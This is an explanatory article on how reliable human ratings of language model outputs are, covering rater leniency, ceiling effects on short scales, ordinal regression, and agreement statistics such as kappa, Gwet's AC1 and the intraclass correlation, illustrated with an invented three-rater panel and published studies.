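# Reliability of human ratings of language model outputs: rater leniency and ceiling effects

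## What a human rating measures and what can make ratings high

A language model is a computer program that writes text (the output) in response to a question or instruction (the prompt). One common way to judge a model is to ask people, called raters, to read its outputs and score them. Some raters are specialists in the subject, and others are paid workers whom researchers recruit online. Raters usually score each output on one or more criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, by choosing a number on a short scale, and the researchers average the numbers. Developers use the results to compare models and to train them.

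Average ratings are often close to the top of the scale. In *Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nine specialists scored three models' answers to 20 common questions about curvature of the spine. All three models averaged above 4.8 out of 6, and nearly two thirds of one model's scores were sixes. Such a result may mean that the answers were excellent, but it may also mean that the raters were generous or missed mistakes, that the questions were easy, or that 20 questions were too few to reveal a failure.

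### A typical evaluation

Health care research offers a good example of how such evaluations usually work. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examined 71 studies, published since 2023, in which people scored what language models wrote on medical matters. Of these, 47 used five raters or fewer, including 22 that used only one or two. Another 21 used six or more, and three described their raters too loosely to classify. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Accuracy was the most common criterion. At least 24 studies used a five-point scale, the most common length, and in another 23 the researchers wrote their own scoring guide.

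The weakness the teams most often acknowledged was that their scores were subjective. Some reported that raters understood the same criterion differently or had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart, and five studies did not define their criteria. Yang and colleagues catalogue methods but do not tally the scores, so their review does not show how common high averages are.

Here is an invented evaluation of this kind. Three raters score the same 20 outputs from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

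| Rater | Fives | Fours | Threes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 0 | 4.95 |
| B | 17 | 3 | 0 | 4.85 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4.30 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 3 | 4.70 |

Raters A and B found little to criticise, but rater C gave more than half of the outputs less than the top score. A headline score of "4.70 out of 5" would wrongly suggest that the whole panel found almost nothing to criticise.

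### What goes into a score

Measurement theory treats a score as a true value plus error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, split the error in two: a bias that stays the same across everything a rater scores, and noise that varies from one score to the next. For output *i* and rater *j*, the judgment that the rater arrives at is then

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ + Lⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here q is the quality of the output, in points on the scale. L is the rater's leniency, which is positive for a rater who scores higher than the quality warrants and negative for one who scores lower. The last term, e, is chance, which includes any peculiar reaction of this rater to this output. For example, if an output deserves a 4, the rater's leniency is 0.5 and chance adds 0.2, the rater arrives at 4.7 and writes down 5.

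The scale also has ends. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, give a formula for scores that a scale cuts off at its minimum and maximum. On a five-point scale it amounts to

xᵢⱼ = min(5, max(1, sᵢⱼ))

with x as the recorded score, apart from rounding to a whole number. A judgment of 5.1 and a judgment of 6.3 both become 5. Some fives are therefore exact and others stand in for something higher, and the two look the same on the page.

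Three properties of ratings follow from this, and people often confuse them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs:

reliability = variance of q ÷ (variance of q + variance of L + variance of e)

Statisticians estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which usually falls between 0 and 1. Reliability is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the ratings, so it depends on the outputs as well as the raters. If the variances are 0.5 for quality, 0.1 for leniency and 0.4 for chance, reliability is 0.5. If the same raters then score outputs that hardly differ, so that the variance of quality drops to 0.05, reliability falls to 0.09 even though the raters are just as careful. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* (2026), a study of answers about an aggressive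 thyroid cancer, attributes its ICCs of only 0.34 to 0.44 largely to scores bunched near the top of the scale.

Agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same output match. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a plan for updating the reporting guidelines in this area, separate it from reliability, which they define as the ability to distinguish between the things measured. Raters can often agree even when reliability is low. In the scoliosis study, exact agreement on the top-scoring model's answers was 50.8%, yet the ICC for a single rater was 0.047, so less than a twentieth of the variation in scores reflected differences between answers. In the invented example, A and B must agree on at least 16 of the 20 outputs because they gave so few scores other than 5.

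Validity is whether a score reflects the quality the researchers meant to measure. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla, 2026) uses the fuller definition from educational testing, in which validity is a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. If raters asked to score accuracy reward a confident tone, their scores may be reliable and agree closely but will still be poor evidence of accuracy.

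The equation also shows why comparing raters cannot reveal a leniency that all of them share. If every rater's leniency rose by half a point and every output's quality fell by half a point, each sum would stay the same, and so would each recorded score. Liljequist and colleagues note that, before any cut-off at the ends of the scale, adding one constant to every rater's bias leaves the ICC unchanged, and that scoring more subjects does not remove the bias. Statistical models of rater severity can place raters relative to one another, but they use the same scores and so have the same limitation. A's scores for the 20 invented outputs are on average 0.65 points higher than C's, which could mean that A is too generous by that amount or that C is too harsh. The same 60 scores could also occur if all three raters were too generous.

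### Five explanations of a high average

Ratings may be high because the outputs are good. Wang and colleagues interpret the sixes given to their top-rated model this way, suggesting that "experts often found its responses excellent with little to add". This reading has some support, because the same specialists, who did not know which model had written which answer, gave sixes to only 21.7% and 18.9% of the other two models' answers, so they were not giving everything the maximum. This is fair evidence that one model did better than the others, but weaker evidence of how good any of them was, since a generous panel can still rank three models correctly.

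Lenient raters can give middling outputs high scores. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles for OpenAI. On a scale of 1 to 7, most raters seldom used the lower end and favoured 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Three raters did not follow this pattern. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish leave open whether the summaries were good or the raters could not tell the levels of the scale apart.

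Overlooked errors raise ratings differently from leniency. A lenient rater inflates the ratings of nearly every output, while a rater who misses a wrong dose or a false date greatly inflates the rating of only the output that contains it. Severe raters can miss such errors as easily as lenient ones. If the whole panel misses the same error, agreement among the raters won't reveal it.

It can be hard to tell from published results whether this has happened. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation*, had five models each write 60 examination questions about severe short-sightedness. Checking the answers against a reference key revealed faults in three of the 60 questions from each of two models, and in none from two others. Yet the scores that two eye specialists gave for content rigour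 did not differ significantly between the models. The specialists may have missed the faults, or they may equally have given the faulty questions low scores that were too few, at three in 60, to affect the comparison.

Ratings may also be high because the questions are too easy, or the top of the scale too low, to separate good answers from better ones. *Distorted correlations among censored data* (2023) gives the example of a mathematics problem that many ten-year-olds solve perfectly. Those who know only the material for their year get the same mark as those who also know the next year's. A ceiling effect is this loss of information when many scores are at or near the maximum. Several of the scoliosis questions were similarly easy, such as "What is scoliosis?" The leading model averaged 5.89 on the meaning of the Cobb angle, the standard measure of the curve, and 4.78 on whether scoliosis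 needs treatment. Some of that drop may come from specialists' disagreements about treatment rather than from a worse answer.

Wang and Li note that the cut-off lowers both the average and the spread, because it trims whatever lies above the maximum. Scores are high because the top mark is too easy to earn, and the cut-off then removes the differences among the outputs that earned it. If a hospital wants to know whether answers meet a minimum standard, uniform scores of five may be enough, provided they are accurate, but they are of little help in choosing between two models that both meet the standard.

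Many top scores do not prove that the ratings are hiding a difference. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, describe a dispute over an experiment on moral judgment. The original study found a difference between two groups, but a replication did not. The original researcher replied that too many people in both groups of the replication had given the maximum rating for a difference to appear. Several other researchers reanalysed the data using different methods, and most of their results contradicted her explanation.

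Finally, an average rating can be accurate for the outputs rated but misleading about the model if too few outputs were rated. A model that fails badly on one prompt in 50 has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 typical prompts without a bad failure. Asking each question only once adds to the problem, because a model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Wang and colleagues asked each question once and list this as a limitation of their study.

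### What a repeat of the evaluation would show

The five explanations fit the same average, but they lead to different expectations if someone runs the evaluation again with one thing changed.

| Explanation | Other raters score the same outputs | The same raters score outputs for harder prompts | The same raters score more outputs for similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | Scores stay high if the new raters are accurate | Scores stay high until the prompts exceed what the model can do | Scores stay high and low ones stay rare |
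| Lenient raters | Scores fall on most outputs if the new raters are less lenient | Scores may fall but remain higher than the outputs deserve | Scores stay high |
| Overlooked errors | Scores fall on the flawed outputs only, if the new raters find the errors | Scores can stay high while the outputs get worse | Scores stay high and undetected errors accumulate |
| No room at the top | Scores stay high | Scores spread out, unless the top mark is still too easy to earn | Scores pile up at the top as before |
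| Too few outputs | Scores stay high | Failures tend to turn up sooner | Occasional low scores appear |

The column on other raters applies only if the new raters differ from the first panel in the respect that is in doubt. They need to be stricter if the worry is leniency, and better informed or given more time to check if the worry is missed errors. A second panel with the same training and instructions may well be as lenient as the first and miss the same errors, so a matching average would add little evidence.

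Harder prompts are more informative, but high scores on them can be misleading. If scores drop and spread out when the prompts get harder, the old prompts were probably too easy. Scores that stay high may mean that the model is very capable, or that raters are missing errors, which are harder to see in difficult answers. An evaluation that moves from common questions to specialist ones may therefore also need raters with more expertise, so that missed errors don't keep the average high.

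More than one explanation can hold at once, and one can hide another. In the invented example, A's scores add up to 99 and C's to 86, a gap of 13 points. None of that gap can come from the nine outputs to which C gave a 5, because A could not score them higher. On the other eleven, A was therefore more generous by an average of at least 13 ÷ 11, or about 1.2 points per output, nearly twice the 0.65-point gap between their overall averages. Some of this difference is chance, since the outputs that C scored low will include a few on which C happened to be harsh. But in general, easy prompts make raters look more alike than they are, because a lenient rater and an accurate one both give a 5 to an output that deserves full marks.

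The gap may exist because C found mistakes that A and B missed, rather than because A and B were lenient. The totals fit both explanations equally well. Someone who knows the subject can check for errors in the three outputs that C scored 3, since A and B gave each of them a 4 or a 5.

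## Recognising a ceiling in the scores

An average as high as the 4.70 out of 5 in the invented example is a reason to look at the individual scores. Four checks show how many scores are at or near the top of the scale and which raters, criteria or models account for them.

### Inspecting the scores

The evaluator begins by drawing bar charts of how often each score occurs, one for each rater, each criterion and each system (a model or model version being compared). A ceiling appears as a tall bar at the maximum score, with shorter bars for the lower scores. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of cognitive tests, shows this in simulated data, where recoding every score above 33 as 33 produced a spike at 33.

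Separate charts matter because a pooled average can combine scores from very different raters. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored text that a language model had extracted from court judgments from 1 to 5. The overall average was 4.61 for the generality of the legal issue as the model had phrased it. On the judgments that both annotators read, one averaged 4.75 and the other 4.32 on this criterion.

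The next check is the share of scores at the maximum. Published results often omit this share, but on a five-point scale readers can calculate its minimum from the average. Scores other than 5 are at most 4, so if a share p of the scores are fives, the average is at most 4 + p. An average of 4.75 therefore requires at least 75% fives, and an average of 4.32 requires at least 32%.

The evaluator then divides the distance from the average to the maximum by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The 60 invented scores have a standard deviation of 0.56, so the distance is (5 − 4.70) ÷ 0.56, or about 0.54 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 29% of them would lie above 5, the highest score a rater can give. Methods that assume a normal curve are therefore a poor fit for these scores. This check needs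 only an average and a standard deviation, so a reader can apply it to most published results.

When the average rating is near the top of the scale, the standard deviation can't be large, so a small one is not in itself a sign of careful raters. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025) show in *Under my umbrella* that on a scale from a to b, an average of m allows a standard deviation of at most √((m − a)(b − m)). On a scale from 1 to 5, that limit is 2 for an average of 3, but only 1.05 for an average of 4.70.

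Last, the evaluator notes which categories each rater never used. The four checks give the following results for the invented panel:

| Rater | Share of fives | Average | Standard deviation | Distance to 5, in standard deviations | Scores never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4.95 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 85% | 4.85 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 45% | 4.30 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1, 2 |
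| All three | 75% | 4.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1, 2 |

Raters A and B used only two points of the five-point scale, and A used the lower one only once. C's scores divide the outputs into three groups, so most of the panel's information about differences between outputs comes from C.

Raters may give no 1s or 2s because no output was that bad. This can be tested by having the same raters score weaker outputs. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports such a test on language models used as raters, whose scores for high-quality reference texts had bunched together. When the models scored translations and summaries from real systems instead, each one's average score fell and its scores spread out more. The bunching had therefore come from the texts rather than from an inability to tell good from bad. The same test would work with people, but it would show only whether they notice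 clearly worse outputs. They might still be unable to tell two good ones apart.

### Why the 15% rule transfers poorly

Health researchers have a rule of thumb that a ceiling effect is present when more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score (Terwee et al., 2007, *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires*). The figure is a convention, since Terwee and colleagues based their criteria on existing guidelines and their own consensus. *Moral judgment of genetic technologies*, a questionnaire study, uses 10% instead and notes that no threshold is universal.

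The 15% limit suits a total over many questions, which can take dozens of values. A single score from 1 to 5 can take only five, and a rater who used all of them equally often would exceed the limit by giving 20% fives. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, a survey of trainee science teachers in Indonesia, applied the limit to single questions. All 22 satisfaction questions exceeded it, with about half of the answers at the maximum. The scores were certainly crowded at the top, but the limit could not help to choose among the questions because all of them exceeded it.

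Health questionnaires also have a different purpose. They have to measure improvement, and a patient who already has the top score cannot show any. In an evaluation of outputs, a good model may earn a large share of top scores. Rater C's share of top scores, 45%, is three times the limit, yet C still separates the outputs better than A or B. It is more useful to check whether the systems under comparison have enough scores below the maximum to tell them apart than whether the share of top scores exceeds a fixed percentage.

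### How a cut-off hides a real difference

A simple threshold model explains why a real difference between systems can almost vanish near the top. It treats the quality that a rater perceives as continuous and assumes that the rater gives a 5 whenever it passes a fixed cut-off. Suppose that perceived quality follows a normal curve for each system, with a standard deviation of 1. If a system's average quality lies d standard deviations above the cut-off, its share of fives is

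share of fives = Φ(d)

where Φ(d) is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a point d standard deviations above its mean. When the average sits exactly on the cut-off, d is 0 and half the outputs get a 5.

Suppose system X is better than system Y by half a standard deviation. On easy prompts, X's average is 2 standard deviations above the cut-off and Y's is 1.5. Harder prompts lower both averages by the same amount.

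| Prompts | X's average relative to the cut-off | Y's average relative to the cut-off | X's fives | Y's fives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2.0 | +1.5 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |
| Harder by 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| Harder by 3.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 |

X is better than Y by the same amount in every row, but the gap in fives is more than four times as large in the middle row as in the others. The gap is largest when the cut-off falls between the two systems' averages, because many outputs of both systems are then close to it. It is smaller on the easy prompts because nearly every output is well above the cut-off, and on the hardest prompts because hardly any output reaches it. On the hardest prompts, the lower scores of a full five-point scale could still separate the systems.

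The smaller gap is harder to detect. Using only the share of fives, a study needs about 3.4 times as many easy prompts as moderately hard ones to detect X's advantage equally well. Someone who saw a gap of 4 points on easy prompts and 19 on harder ones might also decide that X is especially good at difficult questions, even though its advantage is the same on both.

A lenient rater has the same effect as easy prompts. If the cut-off for a five were 1.5 standard deviations lower, the moderately hard prompts would also yield 97.7% and 93.3% fives. Inspecting the scores can therefore show that a ceiling exists, but not whether leniency or easy prompts caused it.

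### A coarse scale or easy prompts

When most scores are fives, a longer scale may help, depending on where the new category goes. In the threshold model, an extra category adds a cut-off, which helps only if many outputs fall on each side of it. Splitting the step between 3 and 4 does not separate outputs that are already above the cut-off for a 5. A new top mark for outputs that are better than good may separate them, if they differ in ways that raters can see.

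The largest available test of a long scale comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research teams compare their translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports about 57,000 ratings across nine language pairs. The raters, mostly professional translators and linguists, read each translation in segments, usually a sentence or a paragraph. They marked every error as minor or major, then scored the segment from 0 to 100.

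The scores still clustered near 100, with a small second peak near 0. The average over all systems was lowest for English to Icelandic, at 72.3, and highest for English to Japanese, at 89.2. Raters also marked few errors. For Czech to Ukrainian, they marked about one minor error in every five segments and one major error in every ten.

In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) looked at the same scores for the best system in each language pair. That system almost always received between 90 and 100 points, and for every source text at least one system scored in that range. The scores therefore showed a ceiling even though the scale had 101 possible values.

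Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random text, and raters scored 96% of these damaged segments lower than the originals. The raters therefore did not give everything a high score, but random text is a crude fault, so this does not show that they caught subtle mistakes.

Two language pairs from that evaluation show how much the ceiling can vary on one scale. In English to Japanese, eight of the twelve machine systems averaged between 89.7 and 91.1. In English to Icelandic, the ten machine systems ranged from 41.0 to 84.3, and almost every one differed significantly from those ranked next to it. Different people rated the two languages, and Kocmi and colleagues note that the Icelandic raters may have been more meticulous. But a difference this large is probably due more to how well the systems handled each language than to the raters.

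Translation also has a natural maximum. Once a translation has no errors, a longer scale cannot raise its accuracy score, and only harder texts can separate two systems that both translate a text perfectly. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes human ratings of one system on both the 2024 test and its 2026 successor. For widely used languages, the 2024 texts were much easier than the 2026 ones and "nearly solved". The raters and some details of the scale changed between the two evaluations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

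If raters consistently prefer one of two outputs that both received the top mark, the scale is too coarse to record a difference that they can see. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) compares models for use in online counselling, first with category ratings and then by ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both received the rating "Good" for 73% of their outputs, so the categories could not separate them. Two other models tied at 54%, but their average ranks were 4.26 and 5.19.

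The study describes both ties as ceiling effects, but the term fits the pair at 54% poorly. Nearly half of those models' outputs fell below the top category, so their scores could have been much higher. A tie like this comes from having few categories, and more prompts or finer categories might have broken it without any change in difficulty.

When raters see no consistent difference between two top-rated outputs, either the prompts were probably too easy or the raters lack the expertise to see how the outputs differ. Harder prompts help show which explanation is right, provided that someone checks whether the lower scores match known errors.

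### What averages and t-tests do to crowded scores

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning their order is meaningful but the distances between them may not be. The step from 4 to 5 could reflect a much larger difference in quality than the step from 3 to 4, but averaging the scores treats the two steps as equal.

Near the ceiling, failures also lower the average in full, while quality beyond the top mark does not raise it. The median (the middle score when all are in order) does not solve the problem, because on a short scale it is 5 whenever more than half the scores are fives, so raters A and B have the same median. The median was less distorted than the average in the simulation with scores cut off at 33, which badly distorted the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

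The t-test is the usual test of whether two averages differ by more than chance. It divides their difference by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance, which depends on the standard deviations. Since a ceiling compresses both the difference and the spread, the resulting t-value can be too large or too small. Wang and Li cite an earlier review in which more than 57% of articles using t-tests on data with ceiling or floor effects ignored the problem. In simulations by the same reviewers, ignoring it biased the estimates and raised the false positive rate.

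Fünderich and colleagues found that, on a seven-point scale with 192 responses in all, a half-point difference near the end of the scale has at least an 80% chance of being statistically significant. In the middle, where scores can vary much more, the chance can be below 25%. These figures compare equal differences in recorded scores, not in quality. In the threshold model, the same difference in quality produces a recorded difference that shrinks from 19 points to 4 as the systems approach the ceiling, and that loss outweighs the gain from a smaller spread.

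Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, describe how treating ordinal scores as ordinary numbers can lead researchers to find a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal ratings does not prevent these errors, so adding up a panel's scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness would not prevent them either. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that mentioned Likert scales (rating scales of this general kind) and analysed ordinal data had treated the data as ordinary numbers.

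### What ordinal regression recovers

The recommended alternative extends the threshold model from one cut-off to all of them. A five-point scale has four cut-offs, τ₁ to τ₄, and the probability that an output from a system with average quality μ receives score k is

P(score = k) = Φ(τₖ − μ) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − μ)

with τ₀ set to minus infinity and τ₅ to plus infinity. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model, one form of ordinal regression. The software estimates the cut-offs and the systems' averages together, and the cut-offs need not be evenly spaced. It can also include terms for individual raters and prompts. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, provide a tutorial for free software.

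Converting the shares of fives for systems X and Y back into distances from the cut-off turns 97.7% and 93.3% on the easier prompts into 2.0 and 1.5 standard deviations. On the harder prompts, 69.1% and 50.0% become 0.5 and 0. X leads by half a standard deviation on both sets, so its apparent extra advantage on harder prompts disappears.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested the gain from ordinal analysis on simulated evaluations of computer-generated text. They fitted ordered probit models to ratings from real evaluations, then used the fitted models to generate new evaluations, each comparing two systems. The ordinal analysis was always more likely than the conventional one to detect a true difference, and with 50 outputs per system it did about as well as the conventional analysis with 100. The simulation favours the ordinal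 method somewhat, because an ordinal model generated the scores. Real raters may follow the model less closely, and the ordinal method would then reduce the number of outputs needed by less.

The model also depends on an assumption about what lies beyond the top cut-off. For example, a steady system might have average quality 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and an erratic one average quality 0.8 and standard deviation 2, with cut-offs at −3, −2, −1 and 0.

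| System | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100.0% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 69.1% | 4.62 |
| Erratic | 97.1% | 91.9% | 81.6% | 65.5% | 4.36 |

The steady system has the higher average score. An ordered probit model that estimates each system's spread separately would rank the erratic one higher, because its best outputs are far above the cut-off for a 5 and raise its underlying average. Kruschke gives a real example in a blog post, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), where a t-test and an ordered probit model rank two films in opposite orders based on their star ratings. In reply to a reader's objections, he accepted that quality should be judged on consistency as well as the underlying average. A hospital might well prefer the steady system because it fails less often.

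*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for stochastic dominance before comparing averages. One group stochastically dominates another if it does at least as well at every cut-off. The steady system dominates the erratic one because a larger share of its outputs reaches each score from 2 to 5. This holds whatever the shape of the underlying curve. The erratic system's higher average, however, depends on assuming that quality above the cut-off follows a normal curve, and the raters recorded nothing about that region.

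Sometimes neither group dominates. Schnuerch and colleagues reanalysed a survey from early in the Covid-19 pandemic in which more Americans rated Donald Trump's response excellent than their state officials' (24% against 21%), but many more also rated his poor (32% against 8%). An overall ranking would have hidden this split, which followed party lines. Likewise, if one model receives more fives and more ones than another, separating the scores by type of prompt is better than declaring a winner.

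For scores on a long scale such as 0 to 100, Wang and Li use a related method, the Tobit model. It treats scores below the maximum as exact and each score at the maximum as meaning "at least this much". The model also assumes a normal curve, and it makes sense only if quality could exceed the maximum. Wang and Li distinguish such cases from those in which the maximum is the true value. If a translation deserves 100 because it has no errors, then 100 is its true score, and a Tobit model would wrongly estimate its quality as higher.

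All these methods rely on scores below the maximum for information about differences, and there are few such scores near a ceiling. If 18 of 20 outputs receive a 5, the system's estimated distance above the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations. With 19 fives it is 1.64, and with 20 it is infinite unless the analyst adds an assumption that keeps it finite. With 20 easy prompts for each system, there is about a 16% chance that X and Y both receive only fives, in which case the scores provide no evidence that X is better.

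The same limit applies to individual outputs. In the invented example, between five and nine of the 20 outputs received a 5 from all three raters. Some of these may be much better than others, but ordinal regression cannot rank them because each has the same scores from the same raters. Only new evidence, such as a direct comparison or a search for errors, can separate them.

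## Measuring agreement when nearly all scores are high

Researchers often report how closely their raters agreed as evidence that the scores are sound. When nearly all the scores are high, the measured agreement depends heavily on which statistic they use. Suppose that in the invented panel, the one output that rater A scored 4 is not among the three that rater B scored 4. The two raters then gave the same score to 16 of the 20 outputs, and their agreement ranges from 80% to slightly worse than chance across common statistics.

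### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

| | B gave 5 | B gave 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gave 5 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| A gave 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which both raters gave the same score, here 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. But A and B gave so many fives that they would have agreed often even if neither had read the outputs. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

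κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater gave the same number of fives and fours but assigned them independently of the other's scores. For A and B, the chance that both give a 5 is 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.8075, and the chance that both give a 4 is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075, so pₑ is their sum, 0.815. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.815) ÷ (1 − 0.815), or −0.08. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so A and B agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

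Ordinary kappa counts a 5 against a 4 as no better than a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa measures the disagreement on an output as the gap between its two scores, or as the square of that gap, which gives near misses less relative weight. A and B used only two neighbouring scores, so weighting makes no difference and their weighted kappa is also −0.08.

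The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, called AC1. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. With two possible scores it is

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of fives averaged over the two raters. For A and B, π is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.76. For a longer scale, AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, gives the chance term as

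pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) ÷ (q − 1)

where πₖ is the average share of score k and q is the number of scores on the scale. Counting all five scores, including the three that A and B never used, raises their AC1 to 0.79. A related coefficient, AC2, gives partial credit in the way that weighted kappa does.

### Four versions of the intraclass correlation

The ICC measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between outputs. It has several versions, and published studies do not always specify which. Let Q, L and E be the variances due to quality, leniency and chance, and let k be the number of raters on the panel.

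| | One rater's scores | Average of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | Q ÷ (Q + L + E) | Q ÷ (Q + (L + E) ÷ k) |
| Consistency | Q ÷ (Q + E) | Q ÷ (Q + E ÷ k) |

With the variances used earlier (0.5 for quality, 0.1 for leniency and 0.4 for chance), absolute agreement is 0.50 for one rater and 0.75 for the average of a panel of three. Consistency is 0.56 for one rater and 0.79 for the panel's average. All four figures describe the same ratings. The panel figures are higher because averaging reduces the effect of each rater's leniency and noise, so a reader who wants to know how far to trust one rater needs the single-rater figures.

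Differences in leniency don't affect the consistency ICC. Suppose a fourth rater, D, scored every output one point lower than rater C did. Their percent agreement would be zero, but their consistency ICC would be 1 because they would rank the outputs in the same order with the same gaps between scores. Their single-rater absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.52.

Consistency is the better choice when every rater scores every output and the evaluator only wants to rank the models, because a constant difference in leniency between raters doesn't change the ranking. Absolute agreement is needed when different raters score different models, because a model could score higher just because its rater was more lenient. It is also needed when a score has to meet a fixed standard.

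The results for A and B are as follows:

| Statistic | What it measures | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the raters gave the same score | 80% |
| Kappa | How far they agreed beyond what their totals would produce by chance | −0.08 |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with credit for near misses | −0.08 |
| AC1 | How far they agreed beyond an estimate of lucky guesses | 0.76 |
| ICC, one rater | How much of the variation in scores reflects differences between outputs | −0.09 |

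The estimated share of variation can fall below zero when the outputs' average scores differ less than expected by chance. A true share cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is best read as zero.

### The dispute over kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described cases in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is low. Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters decided whether each of 125 people had a trait. Both found it in 118 people, and they disagreed about the other seven. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was 94.6%, so the coefficient (Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa) was −0.03. Gwet considers this the opposite of what intuition suggests.

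Gwet argues that the chance term in kappa is too large because it treats every rating as a guess, when raters guess only on hard cases. With AC1, he tries to estimate how often they guess. A rater who guessed between two scores every time would use each about equally often, so he takes lopsided scores as a sign that few were guesses. He estimates the share of cases in which at least one rater guessed as 4π(1 − π), which is 36% for A and B. Raters would agree by luck in half of those cases, which gives the 0.18 in the formula.

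This reasoning is risky when raters may be lenient. Gwet's model assumes that any rating that is not a guess is correct. A rater who gives fives out of habit is not guessing, but the scores may still be wrong. The more fives such a rater gives, the smaller AC1's correction for chance agreement becomes.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet's chance term equals the probability that two independent raters with equal shares of fives would *disagree*. As scores become more lopsided, that probability falls, so AC1 rises for the same percent agreement while kappa falls. AC1 can approach 1 when the two raters' scores are unrelated. If two people each gave a 5 to a random 95% of outputs, they would agree 90.5% of the time on average, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90.

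Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each give a positive rating in 90% of cases. These raters must agree on at least 80% of cases, and at that minimum AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. A and B are in almost the same position, since their 16 agreements are also the fewest possible.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, which labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. If the scale were applied to AC1, even the least agreement A and B could have had would be labeled "substantial". Vach and Gerke reject applying the scale to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also rejects it, although the paper lists lower sensitivity to skewed data as an advantage of Gwet's coefficients. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 might have a role of its own, with labels designed for it.

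An experiment with known right answers supports Gwet's position. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they could tell which agreements were right and estimate how many were due to luck. They grouped the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 pairs and compared seven statistics with the agreement that remained after subtracting luck. Plain percent agreement predicted it best, accounting for 84% of its variation between sessions, but was 13 percentage points too high on average. AC1 was second at 72%, and kappa accounted for 31%. In the most uneven sessions, where one answer was right 99% of the time, kappa averaged 0.04 when the true figure was 0.56.

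The benchmark in this experiment was itself a form of agreement, which favours statistics that track agreement. Zhao and colleagues also designed the bars so that people would guess between the two longest, and such guesses are equally likely to go either way. A lenient panel that tends to give a 5 when unsure makes errors in one direction, and the experiment did not test how the statistics perform in that case.

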